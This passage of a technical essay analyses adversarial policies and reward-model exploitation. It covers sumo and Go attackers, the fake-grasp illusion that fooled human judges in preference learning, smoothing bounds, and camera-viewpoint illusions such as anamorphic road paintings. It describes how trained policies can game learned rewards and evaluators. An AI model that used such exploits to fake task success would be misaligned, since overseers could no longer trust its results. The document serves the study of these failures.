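Masking doesn't change the physics, so the attacker, with the same body and policy, can still physically block the runner. If it had been winning by obstruction, a runner that could not locate it should have done at least as badly, because the runner could no longer steer around it. Instead, the masked runner won 99% of games. Masking had not made the runner better in general, since it lost to the normal blocker far more often than the unmasked runner did. The attacker must therefore have been winning through the joint positions that the runner observed. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear.

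The test shows how the attack reaches the runner but not why those positions make it fall. It also shows that a trained policy can do worse with more information. This runner did much better without information about the attacker, whereas an ideal reasoner would never be worse off for having it, because it could ignore whatever was useless.

Bui and colleagues tried the reverse, setting the attacker's information about the victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, the attack of Gleave and colleagues still won 48% of games, compared with 56% before, while the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%. Most of the attack was therefore a routine that did not depend on the victim's response. Such a routine should be easier for a robot to learn than one that needs constant adjustment. I would not rely on their Kick and Defend figures, which are suspiciously identical with and without blinding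 for every method.

### What the victim's network does

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim receives. In the sumo games, the opponent's joint positions are 24 numbers for human-shaped bodies and 15 for ants, and the attack did much worse against the ants. But this compares only two bodies, and a four-legged ant is presumably harder to topple. Bui and colleagues offer another explanation, that an ant can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. Their own attacker rarely won in Sumo Ants but won or drew 80% of its games.

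The activations inside the victim's network are more informative. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps of play against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from play against one normal opponent, and computed how probable the other activations were under this model. A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, here 20 of them. The activations were least probable when the victim played the attacker. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as probable as fresh data from play against the first one, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as improbable as against the random opponent.

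These results fit the idea that the attacker pushes the victim into situations that self-play did not prepare it for. But unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the attack. The victim's activations were only slightly more probable against a random opponent than against the attacker, yet the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. The attacker had found the unfamiliar situations in which the victim acts badly.

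A similar attack worked in Go, where an attacker can only place stones or pass. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that tricked a strong Go program into passing too early. The program was playing without its usual search through future moves, and it lost 247 of 250 games this way. The paper conjectures that these games were very different from the program's self-play games.

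### Retraining against the attacker

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner in You Shall Not Pass for another 20 million steps against its attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents in equal parts worked better. The runner resisted its attacker and became only a little worse at ordinary play, with the normal blocker's win rate rising from 48% to 57% (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

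Repeating the attack against the retrained runner produced a new attacker that won 88% of games, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that retraining had made the runner meaningfully more robust, since the new attacker had to resort to contact. That is reasonable for one game and one round of retraining. The Go results are less encouraging, because physical contact can't explain the attacker's wins there. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that after nine rounds of alternately training victim and attacker, a new attacker still beat the victim in 81% of games when the victim examined 512 positions per move. With 4,096 positions the attacker won only 4%, so extra search protected the program better than nine rounds of training had.

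Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, argue that a victim trained against one attacker overfits to it. They let the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the victim always practises against something close to its worst opponent. They prove that on average the victim approaches the most robust policy possible, though the proof covers only policies that list a separate probability for every action in every state. They tested neural networks in another simulated sumo game, where victims trained this way were harder to exploit than those trained by self-play.

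They also studied attackers that misbehave only some of the time. At each step the agent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and its ordinary policy otherwise:

π = (1 − ε)·π_ordinary + ε·π_adversarial.

An attacker with ε = 0.2 could win as often as one with full control while looking much more normal. Liu and colleagues note that a single still image is enough to spot the original attack. They prove that the victim's expected reward can change by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is again the factor that discounts later rewards and each reward lies between 0 and 1. This bound is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 it equals 20,000ε, but the total reward can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.5%. A policy that behaves normally most of the time could therefore still do a lot of damage.

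### A person across the road

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed physical contact. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. It earns 1 point for picking up each box and 2 for delivering it, and loses 0.005 points per step, up to 500 steps. A simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives about a dozen numbers, including the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart. Of these numbers, the human can influence only its own two coordinates, which are irrelevant to the task.

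Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum of 6 points. For each robot they then trained three adversarial humans, whose reward was the negative of the robot's. These attackers trained for as many steps as the robots, 800,000, whereas attackers in the robot contests trained for a much smaller fraction of their victims' steps. The robots lost much of their average score, in the worst case 126% of it, which made the score negative. In a typical failure, the human loiters near a corner of the map, and the robot stops on its way to the second box and stays frozen for the rest of the episode.

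Some adversarial humans also worked on robots they had not trained against. One lowered a robot's average return by 6.05 points, and sometimes an adversarial human trained against a different robot did more harm than those trained against the robot itself.

The number of dimensions alone can't easily explain this, because the attacker here controls two numbers, compared with 15 in the ant contests where the attack failed. Where the human had been during the robot's training seems to matter more. A random walk stays near its starting point, so the robots had little experience of a human in the corners, and their networks had not learned to ignore the human's position. Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human who covered more of the map by walking 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning. Each of these robots averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversarial human. Lim and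 Soh caution that such coverage may be impossible in more complex settings, which have far more situations to cover.

Agents that take no part in the victims' task can also make victims fail in busier environments. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such "neutral" agents, which cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two scenarios of a driving simulator. The neutral agents could not observe the victims' rewards, so Peng and colleagues rewarded them for harming or delaying the victims, using a network that estimated this reward from partial observations. The attackers were therefore also trained on a learned reward, which was accurate enough to make them effective. But a car can delay other cars simply by being in front of them,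 so attributing these results to what the victims observe would require something like the masking test or Lim and Soh's uncrossable road.

Robots can also freeze without any attacker. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a sidewalk-navigation policy that stops at a crossing while a pedestrian stays nearby and tries nothing else, such as edging forward, until a person intervenes. Stopping for a nearby pedestrian is sensible at first, but Lim and Soh's robots had no reason to stop for the human across the road.

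### When the victim is a scorer

In their slides, Gleave and colleagues remark that a reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimises a reward model is an adversary for that model. The two problems match closely in form, because if a frozen reward model replaces the victim, the policy still faces a one-player problem in which a fixed network is part of the environment. The experiments therefore address one doubt about reward training by showing that, in simulation, a search without access to a network's gradients can find its errors by moving a body around, even when the network had performed well against ordinary opponents.

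The win rates do not carry over to reward models, because a runner and a reward model fail differently. A runner acts at every step, so one bad movement can leave it off balance and lead to a worse one, and any mistake that ends in a fall is enough for the attacker. A robot exploiting a reward model gains only if the model's error is a high score. Causing one particular error is usually harder than causing any error, as the attacks with coloured rectangles suggest. However, a runner can recover from a stumble, while a reward model that scores only the final state has no later step in which to correct a wrong score.

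The search budgets also differ. At 70 steps per attempt, as in the drawer experiment, 20 million steps would be about 286,000 attempts, more than 50 times as many as in a *CriticHack* run. However, Gleave and colleagues' attackers started from scratch, while robots in reward training usually start with some skill. Liu and colleagues' partial attackers suggest that an exploit can consist mostly of ordinary behaviour, which would make it easier to find for a policy that already behaves ordinarily.

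Neither victim received camera images. Lim and Soh's robots had perfect information about every position and failed anyway, so better vision would not by itself protect a learned model from this kind of error. But the attackers had a simple way to influence their victims, which Gleave and colleagues list as a limitation. Moving a joint changes the corresponding number in the victim's input and need not change the others, while a camera image doesn't allow this separate control. The sumo comparison between 24 and 15 numbers therefore gives no usable estimate for a reward model that receives images.

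Simulation also removes most of the difficulty that defeated early printed attacks. The victims received exact positions, without blur, glare or sensor noise. The attackers faced some variation, such as random starting positions and randomness in the victim's actions, and the best of them still won most of their games, so their exploits worked over some range of conditions. But nobody in these studies measured how precisely the attacker had to hold its pose. Lying on the floor would probably still work against a victim with an imperfect camera, while an exploit that requires the elbow angle to be right within a fraction of a degree would not. Experiments on hardware are becoming feasible, as *RoboStriker* (2026) reports running learned boxing policies on real humanoid robots, though it does not study attacks.

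The masking test could be adapted to reward models, even though the win rates cannot. Suppose a robot earns a high score while the drawer is still shut. Engineers could replace the arm in the images with the background behind it and score the attempt again. If the score fell sharply, the arm's posture or position had probably caused the high score. If it stayed high, the error would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the model matches the drawer to the instruction. Engineers would also need to mask the arm in some attempts that really succeeded, because removing it might lower any score, just as masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker.

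## Expected reward as an average over conditions

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward over conditions that change from one attempt to the next. The mug starts a little further left, the gripper slips, or a cloud dims the window. A robot is therefore more likely to exploit a reward-model error that raises its score on almost every attempt than one that does so only in rare circumstances and adds little to the average. EOT tends to produce patterns that work across a wide range of conditions for much the same reason, but a policy's objective differs from EOT's in ways that change which exploits the policy is likely to learn.

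### Two objectives side by side

Without the penalty for visible changes, the attacker who uses EOT solves

maximise E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *t*(*x̂*))], with *t* drawn from *T*.

For the robot, let ξ stand for the physical conditions of one attempt, such as friction and the starting positions of the objects. The policy π then produces a scene *s*(π, ξ), and training solves

maximise E[*r*(*t*(*s*(π, ξ)))], with ξ and *t* drawn from the conditions of training.

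The policy replaces the altered picture *x̂*, and the reward score replaces the probability of the wanted label. The usual reinforcement learning objective adds up discounted rewards over many steps, but reduces to this form when the reward comes only at the end. In *CriticHack*, for example, Luo and colleagues gave one score after the last of 75 decisions, with a discount factor of .999. The discount multiplies every score by about 0.93, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

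When the robot trains in a simulator, engineers choose the conditions, much as Athalye and colleagues chose *T*. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and others report that policies often learn behaviour that suits one simulator and fails on a real robot. They varied the simulated physics during training and got policies that worked on a real arm. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the resulting objective as an average inside an average. The inner average covers everything that can happen in a simulator with physics ξ, and the outer average covers the values of ξ, which the training program draws afresh at the start of each episode. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) lists surface appearance, masses, friction and time delays among the parameters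 that engineers can vary. Engineers randomise the simulator so that useful skills carry over to the real robot, but the averaging also favours exploits that carry over, provided the reward model makes the same errors on real images.

Because of the logarithm, EOT penalises failure in any one view more heavily than reward training does. In the earlier example with three views, the picture that worked moderately well in all of them scored higher under EOT. A policy that received the same probabilities as rewards would do better with the other picture, which fails in one view but has the higher mean. Reinforcement learning therefore favours behaviour that works across a wide range of conditions, but it can also favour behaviour that fails completely in some conditions if the rewards in the others are high enough.

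### How the policy's problem differs from the attacker's

Reward training has no counterpart to EOT's penalty for visible changes, although some methods penalise a policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. The robot can also earn a high score correctly by opening the drawer, so an exploit has to compete with doing the task. A printed turtle has no correct way to get the label its attacker wants.

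The policy also learns from scores, while EOT uses gradients. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, compared the two kinds of search on classifiers that average over random noise. Their gradient-free method relies on the identity

∇E[*F*(*x* + δ)] = E[δ·*F*(*x* + δ)] / σ²,

where *F* is the network's output for a label and δ is random noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker tries many random changes, weights each by the output that followed, and averages them. Basic reinforcement-learning methods use a similar estimate, in which actions that preceded high scores become more frequent. The estimate is right on average and needs only outputs, yet Salman and colleagues found the attack "quite weak". They suspected that the estimates vary too much from one sample to the next.

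A calculation supports them and suggests that searching with scores alone is easier for a robot. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of *n* numbers, and the attacker subtracts the output for the unchanged input before averaging. With *m* samples, the typical error of the estimate is √((*n* + 1)/*m*) times the size of the gradient. With 128 samples, the error is 4.9 times the gradient for a small picture with 3,072 values and 34 times for one with 150,528. For the roughly 420 joint values of the drawer experiment, it would be 1.8 times after 126 attempts and 0.29 times after 5,040. The calculation makes the robot's task look easier than it is, because real scores are not weighted sums and the scene varies between attempts. But it shows that searching with scores alone is much less difficult over a few hundred joint values than over every pixel.

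An arm's physical limits may also rule out every good exploit, in which case more training doesn't help. The scenes it can reach may produce no image that the reward model scores wrongly, or only images that work for one lamp position.

Having to guess the conditions also puts the attacker at a disadvantage compared with the robot. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more exact model of the printer would have allowed smaller changes to the turtle's texture. A robot that trains on a real workbench only needs an exploit that works under the conditions on that workbench. If the lamp never moves during training, the average includes no penalty for an exploit that would fail if it did.

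### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how these averages decide between honest work and an exploit. Suppose a reward model scores an ordinary failure 0.1 and a real success 0.9, and that an honest policy succeeds in 60% of attempts. If a behaviour works in a share *w* of conditions and scores *h* when it works, its mean score is

0.1 + *w*·(*h* − 0.1).

The honest policy therefore averages 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. The last column of the table gives the average logarithm, which EOT would use to rank the same behaviours.

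| Behaviour | Score when it works | Share of conditions | Mean score | Mean logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.9 | 60% | 0.58 | −0.984 |
| Narrow exploit | 1.0 | 2% | 0.118 | −2.257 |
| Broad exploit | 0.7 | 95% | 0.67 | −0.454 |
| Narrow exploit in a repeatable laboratory | 1.0 | 80% | 0.82 | −0.461 |

The narrow exploit earns a perfect score when it works, but it works so rarely that its mean reward is barely above that of failing every time. The broad exploit never scores as high as a real success, but it has a higher mean than attempting the task honestly because it almost always works. In a laboratory where each attempt closely resembles the last, the narrow exploit might work 80% of the time, which would give it the highest mean of the four. Averaging the logarithm, as EOT does, would still rank the broad exploit slightly higher.

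The ranking by mean reward depends on how often the honest policy succeeds. It overtakes the broad exploit once it succeeds in more than 71% of attempts, so the broad exploit has its largest advantage while the robot is still poor at the task. A repeatable laboratory should also raise the honest policy's success rate. If that rate rose to 95%, the honest policy's mean reward would be 0.86, higher than that of either exploit. But a policy that has already adopted an exploit may no longer attempt the task often enough to reach that success rate.

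The jump from 2% to 80% may take only a modest gain in precision. Suppose the exploit requires an object's two coordinates on the table and its rotation to each fall within a certain window, and that the errors in each are independent and follow a bell curve. A success rate of 2% means that each number falls inside its window about 27% of the time, so the window extends 0.35 standard deviations to either side. A rate of 80% requires about 93% for each number, or 1.80 standard deviations, so reducing the scatter by a factor of about five is enough.

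Real reward models may separate success from failure less sharply than this invented one. Over 20,992 simulated drawer attempts, one of the reward models that Luo and colleagues tested gave successes a mean score of .651, wrong-object failures .701, and other failures .137. With these scores, a policy that opens the wrong drawer in 55% of attempts earns about as much reward on average as one that opens the right drawer in 60%, if the remaining attempts of both are other failures. Opening the wrong drawer doesn't depend on a delicate pose or a particular shadow, so it could easily work in 55% of conditions.

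The average applies only to conditions that the policy cannot detect. A printed turtle has the same pattern in every photograph, but a policy can look at the scene and choose what to do, as the simulated laser did when it changed its beam. Suppose the policy could recognise the 2% of conditions in which the narrow exploit works, use it there, and do the task as intended otherwise. Its mean reward would rise from 0.58 to 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.58 = 0.588, a gain so small that training might never distinguish it from ordinary variation in scores. Some conditions will also be invisible to the policy. Luo and colleagues, for instance, scored attempts with a camera separate from the two that fed the policy, so a reflection in the scoring camera might not appear in the policy's images.

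### Finding the exploit at all

Even the exploit with the highest mean score must occur during training before reinforcement learning can make it more frequent. Suppose random variation in the policy's actions produces the necessary movements once in 10,000 attempts. A *CriticHack* training run then contains about 0.5 occurrences on average, which is why the earlier calculation gave only a 40% chance of at least one. The exploit also has to occur in conditions where it works. The broad exploit therefore produces an average of about 0.48 high scores per run. The narrow one produces 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.01, so it would succeed in roughly one training run in a hundred. In the repeatable laboratory, the narrow exploit's average is 0.4 high scores per run.

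A narrow working range therefore lowers an exploit's mean score and makes it harder to find. Both disadvantages mostly disappear on a workbench where conditions are repeatable.

One lucky attempt is probably not enough for a policy to learn an exploit. Luo and colleagues updated their policies after every 126 attempts. If the movements initially occur once in 10,000 attempts, and the update after a lucky attempt makes them *k* times as frequent, the next round would contain about 126*k*/10,000 repetitions. *k* has to be about 80 for the next round to contain one repetition. If the exploit works in only 2% of conditions, *k* has to be about 4,000 for the next round to contain one more success. Without further successes, later updates would not reinforce the movements.

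This estimate treats the exploit as all or nothing, so it may understate the robot's chance of learning it. If a half-finished version scores 0.3, training can make half-finished versions common and then improve on them. The effective sticker positions that Wei, Guo and Yu found were clustered, which suggests that for some visual errors, similar attempts could also be useful to the robot.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to discover exploits that the starting policy already commits. In one of Luo and colleagues' studies, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, the first round of 126 attempts would contain about 18 examples. A strange pose with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be more than a thousand times rarer at the start.

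### What random pixel noise rules out

The effect of averaging over sensor noise can be bounded exactly. This kind of averaging is called randomised smoothing, and it replaces a model's output for a picture with its average output over many noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used it to defend a classifier by outputting the most common label across the noisy copies. They proved that small enough changes to the picture cannot alter the result. Salman and colleagues proved a version for any score between 0 and 1, which includes most learned rewards after rescaling.

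Let *h*(*x*) be the score of picture *x*, and let

*ĥ*(*x*) = E[*h*(*x* + ε)]

be its mean score when independent, bell-shaped noise ε with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value. A policy that receives noisy pictures and maximises its expected reward is, in effect, maximising *ĥ*. Suppose that a picture of a shut drawer has a mean score of 0.1, and that a change δ to the picture raises it to 0.9. The size of the change, |δ|, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. How small can |δ| be?

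The answer comes from imagining the reward model that is easiest to exploit. Its mean score over noisy copies of the original must be 0.1, so it can give the full score of 1 to only a tenth of them. The best tenth to choose consists of the copies that become most common, relative to before, once the picture moves by δ. A noisy picture *z* becomes more common by the factor

exp(δ·(*z* − *x*)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)),

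which grows as *z* lies further from *x* in the direction of δ. The easiest model to exploit therefore gives a 1 to the tenth of copies that lie furthest in that direction, and a 0 to all others.

Only the distance along δ now matters, and in that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28σ from its centre. For 90% of the noisy copies to lie beyond that boundary, the changed picture has to be 1.28σ past it. The total distance is 2.56σ, and since this was the easiest possible model, no other model can be exploited with a smaller change. The general rule is

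Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*(*x* + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*(*x*)) ≤ |δ|/σ,

where Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *u*. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 1.28 + 1.28.

Cohen and colleagues proved their result with an argument of this kind, and Salman and colleagues proved the general rule by bounding how steeply *ĥ* can rise. Neither proof assumes anything about the network. Both still hold if the picture is compressed or resized after the noise is added, because those steps can count as part of *h*.

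The bound is tiny compared with the changes a robot can make. Athalye and colleagues simulated noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even at 0.1, the minimum change is only 0.256. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of size 1.0 could alter a single value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The table applies the bound to a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and assumes that the robot changes each affected value by 0.3.

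| Change to the picture | Size of the change | Noise needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by one step of an 8-bit file | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| A gripper's outline shifts by one pixel (300 values) | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| A mug moves to a new place (15,000 values) | 36.7 | 14.3 |
| A forearm covers a quarter of the picture (37,632 values) | 58.2 | 22.7 |

The last column gives the standard deviation at which the bound would guarantee that the change cannot raise the mean score from 0.1 to 0.9. A value above 1 means noise larger than the whole range from black to white, which would make the camera useless. Moving a mug changes the image by more than a hundred times the 0.256 limit. Even for a change of one step per value, the bound doesn't rule out such a rise in score. Real noise may well stop a pattern that fine, since Kurakin and colleagues found that printing and photographing destroyed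 many such patterns, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Deliberately adding noise doesn't help much. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a classifier with noise of σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and one with σ = 1.00 labelled 44% correctly. With the larger noise, they could guarantee the right label for 12% of pictures against all changes up to size 3.0. Salman and colleagues trained their networks on attacks against the smoothed classifier, which raised the guaranteed share at size 3.5 from 9% to 17%. In both cases, these changes are still much smaller than the change to an image when a mug is moved.

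The theorem is more useful when *x* is a position instead of a picture. Suppose an arm aims to put a block at some point on the table, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 mm in each direction. The mean score is then an average over the places where the block might land, and the same proof applies. Moving the aim from a point with a mean score of 0.1 to one with a mean score of 0.9 requires at least 5.1 mm. If the reward model errs only when the block is within half a millimetre of one spot, no aim will earn the policy a high mean score.

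The same scatter also helps the search. A reward model might give a block a high score on one side of a line and a low score on the other. A perfectly precise arm's score would then not improve until it aimed across the line. With scatter, a few attempts land on the better side before the arm aims there, so the mean score rises gradually as the aim approaches the line. Although scatter eliminates the narrowest errors, it therefore makes the wider ones easier to find.

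### How random errors predict nearby ones

The smoothing bound gives a minimum distance to an exploit. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied the opposite problem, using a classifier's mistakes on noisy pictures to estimate how close its nearest mistake must be. They started with a linear model, for which all errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ leads to a wrong answer with probability μ, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

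*d* = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *d* is 0.23. The noise typically moves a picture with 3,072 values by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy picture is, even though only 1% of noisy pictures produce errors.

Ford and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave similarly. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. They tested classifiers trained normally, on noisy pictures, and adversarially, meaning that the network learns from attacks on itself. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the linear formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

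Individual pictures vary more. For one picture, 0.21% of the noisy copies received the label "frog". The formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that label at distance 0.246, and the attack found it at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

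These results suggest a different picture from the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described. When Ford and colleagues drew flat slices through the space of images, an error found by random noise and one found by a gradient attack often lay in the same large region, which had a nearly straight edge. The gradient attack had found the part of the region closest to the original image. Someone who can make large changes to build an exploit doesn't have to stay near that edge. An exploit 1.28σ past a flat edge still succeeds 90% of the time under noise with standard deviation σ, so large regions contain exploits that work under a wide range of conditions. However, the slices cover only a few images and two dimensions at a time, and some show more complicated shapes.

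For any model, if a share μ of a picture's copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a reward model, this means that if 1% of the noisy pictures of a shut drawer get a high score, at least half of them are within 2.33σ of a picture that does. An attacker who can edit the image file could make that small change, but the robot arm may have no movement that produces it.

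The more things an attacker can vary, the more a careful search gains over random tries. Suppose each random try adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to *n* independent numbers, and 1% of tries cause an error. If the error boundary is flat, the nearest error is 2.33σ away regardless of *n*, while a typical random try moves about σ√*n*.

| What the attacker varies | Independent numbers | Typical random try | Typical try divided by distance to nearest error |
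|---|---|---|---|
| Position and rotation of an object | 3 | 1.7σ | 0.7 |
| Joint values in the drawer experiment | 420 | 20.5σ | 8.8 |
| Pixel values of a small picture | 3,072 | 55.4σ | 24 |
| Pixel values of a larger picture | 150,528 | 388σ | 167 |

Someone who edits 150,528 pixel values can find errors extremely close to a picture, even when random noise almost never causes one. A robot arm that only chooses where an object ends up has no such advantage, because the nearest error is slightly further away than a typical random try. The mistakes that turn up in its random attempts are therefore a fairly good guide to the ones training could find. Controlling the 420 joint values falls in between, though many of them have little effect on the final picture, so the effective number is probably lower.

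Testing with pixel noise cannot replace testing under other conditions. Training an Inception v3 network on noisy pictures raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in simulated fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under altered contrast. On another set of pictures, adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from about 85% to 55%. File compression can also lower accuracy sharply. The noise-trained network labelled 57% of very noisy pictures correctly when it received them directly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

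## What changes when the camera is fixed or the robot moves it

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to fake grasping an object by placing its manipulator between the object and the camera. The people judging the videos were fooled. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, the judges saw the robot from only one perspective. The illusion only had to work from that position, whereas an altered road sign has to fool cameras at many distances and angles. Laboratory cameras often stand still too, which makes some exploits much easier.

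### A grasp that only looked like one

The robot was learning by a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns to give every moment of behaviour a reward that explains these choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that it gives the two clips, the model assumes that

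chance of preferring clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the network's rewards, and people keep comparing new clips.

A convincing illusion shrinks the difference in reward between a real grasp and a fake one. Under the formula, the totals for the two clips differ by 2.94 if judges prefer the real grasp in 95% of comparisons, but by only 0.41 if they prefer it in 60%. With the smaller difference, a hand that can fake a grasp much more often than it can perform one may earn more reward by faking.

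The human judges marked the fake grasps as good, so a better reward network would not have corrected the mistake. In the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues tested, the network received the robot's observations and actions as numbers, and only the people watched video. OpenAI did not report what the grasping robot's network received, but even with the hand's exact position, it would have learned to reward the fake grasps.

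More feedback does not necessarily help either, because judges cannot mark down a fake grasp that they believe is real. Christiano and colleagues found that more feedback does prevent other failures. When they trained the reward network only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. Judges who see such a rally can mark it down.

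OpenAI fixed the problem without moving the camera, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped the judges estimate how far the hand was from the object. It gave no figures for how often the hand faked a grasp before or after the change. A reward model that scores images would have to learn to use such lines to estimate depth, probably from examples that include faked grasps.

### What one camera leaves out

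A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A point that is *X* to the side of the lens, *Y* above it and *Z* in front of it appears in the picture at

(*f*·*X*/*Z*, *f*·*Y*/*Z*),

where *f* is the focal length. If we double *X*, *Y* and *Z* together, the point stays in the same place in the picture. A hand can therefore appear to be at an object while being anywhere on the line between the object and the lens.

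The main remaining clues to the hand's distance are its size, its shadow and what it covers. Size is a weak clue when the hand is close to the object. If the camera is 1 metre from the object, a hand 10 cm in front of the object looks 11% larger than one that has reached it. Somebody who has watched only short clips may not know how large the hand should look.

The illusion is also easier to find than the grasp. Suppose a grasp requires the hand to be within 1 cm of the right position in each of three directions, which gives a target of 8 cubic centimetres. If the illusion convinces the judges whenever the hand is in line with the object and up to 20 cm in front of it, the target is a tapering column of about 65 cubic centimetres, eight times the volume. The illusion also doesn't require the hand to close its fingers properly or keep hold of anything.

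### Drawing for a single viewpoint

Artists have long used the missing depth in a single view. An anamorphic picture, such as a street painting that seems to be a hole in the pavement, is distorted so that it looks right from only one position. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) used the technique to paint the image of a car onto a road so that the camera of an approaching vehicle would show an obstacle.

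The size of the painting follows from similar triangles. Let the camera be at height *H*, and let the imaginary car be *h* tall and stand at distance *d*. A line from the lens over the top of that car meets the road some way behind it, so the painting has to extend beyond *d* by

*L* = *d*·*h* / (*H* − *h*),

and its far edge has to be *H*/(*H* − *h*) times as wide as its near edge. For a camera 1.5 metres up and a car 1 metre tall at a distance of 8 metres, the painting is 16 metres long and three times as wide at the far end.

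An attacker who knows the viewpoint needs little else. Shuvo and Hossain searched over only the distance, width and height of the imaginary car, scoring each candidate with an old object detector, YOLOv2. They then tested the result on four other detectors, only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The illusion began to work when the vehicle was within about 10 metres, and it was succeeding in every frame before the vehicle reached 7 metres, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph. Between 3 and 9 metres, where an attack that worked in every frame would score 100%, it scored 71% in sunshine and 56% in rain. Against RetinaNet, the detector least affected, it scored 27%.

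These tests varied the distance, speed, weather and light, but Shuvo and Hossain report none with the camera off to one side. Going by the formula, if the camera moved sideways by *y*, the top of the imaginary car would shift sideways by *y*·*h*/*H* relative to its base. With the numbers above, a camera 1 metre to the side would show a car leaning over by 67 cm. A vehicle that keeps to its lane seldom moves that far sideways, so a road suits this attack.

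The painted car also differs from the printed patches described earlier because it did look like a car from where the camera was, and a person given the same still image might also mistake it for one. Inside the detector YOLOv5, the features that the painting produced correlated at about 0.97 with those of an ordinary car picture. As with the fake grasp, the picture looks ordinary but the scene is not the one it seems to show.

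A robot arm without paint can still arrange objects so that they line up from the camera's position. Suppose the camera is 60 cm above a table and 80 cm horizontally from the back edge of a block 5 cm tall. By the same formula, a second block standing on the table 7.3 cm behind that edge will appear to rest on top of the first, and will look only 8% smaller than if it were really there. A robot told to stack the blocks could earn a high score this way if its reward model isn't sensitive to the small difference in size and the odd shadow.

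Moving the camera a little hardly spoils this illusion. Shifting it 20 cm sideways moves the second block's apparent position by 1.7 cm, so the stack looks slightly off-centre. Raising it by 30 cm reveals the illusion more clearly, because it exposes a strip of table 2.6 cm wide between the blocks. A test that shifts the camera by a few centimetres may therefore miss illusions made with low objects under a high camera.

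### A projection that works from many viewpoints

By contrast, Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, tried to make one pattern that works wherever the camera is. They projected a faint pattern of light onto an object to make three image classifiers misclassify it. To design the pattern, they photographed the object from 18 positions under different projected patterns and used the photographs to build a digital copy, much like the copies Yuan and Zhang used to map where patches work. The copy also reproduced the effect of the projector's light. They adjusted the pattern for 30 steps, averaging its effect over all 18 views and the three classifiers, which is EOT with a fixed list of camera positions. They then projected the result onto the real object and photographed it from 20 new positions, up to 57 degrees to the side in one of the scenes.

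They repeated the attack on three objects, optimising over fewer views. The table gives the attack's success rate across the new positions and the three classifiers.

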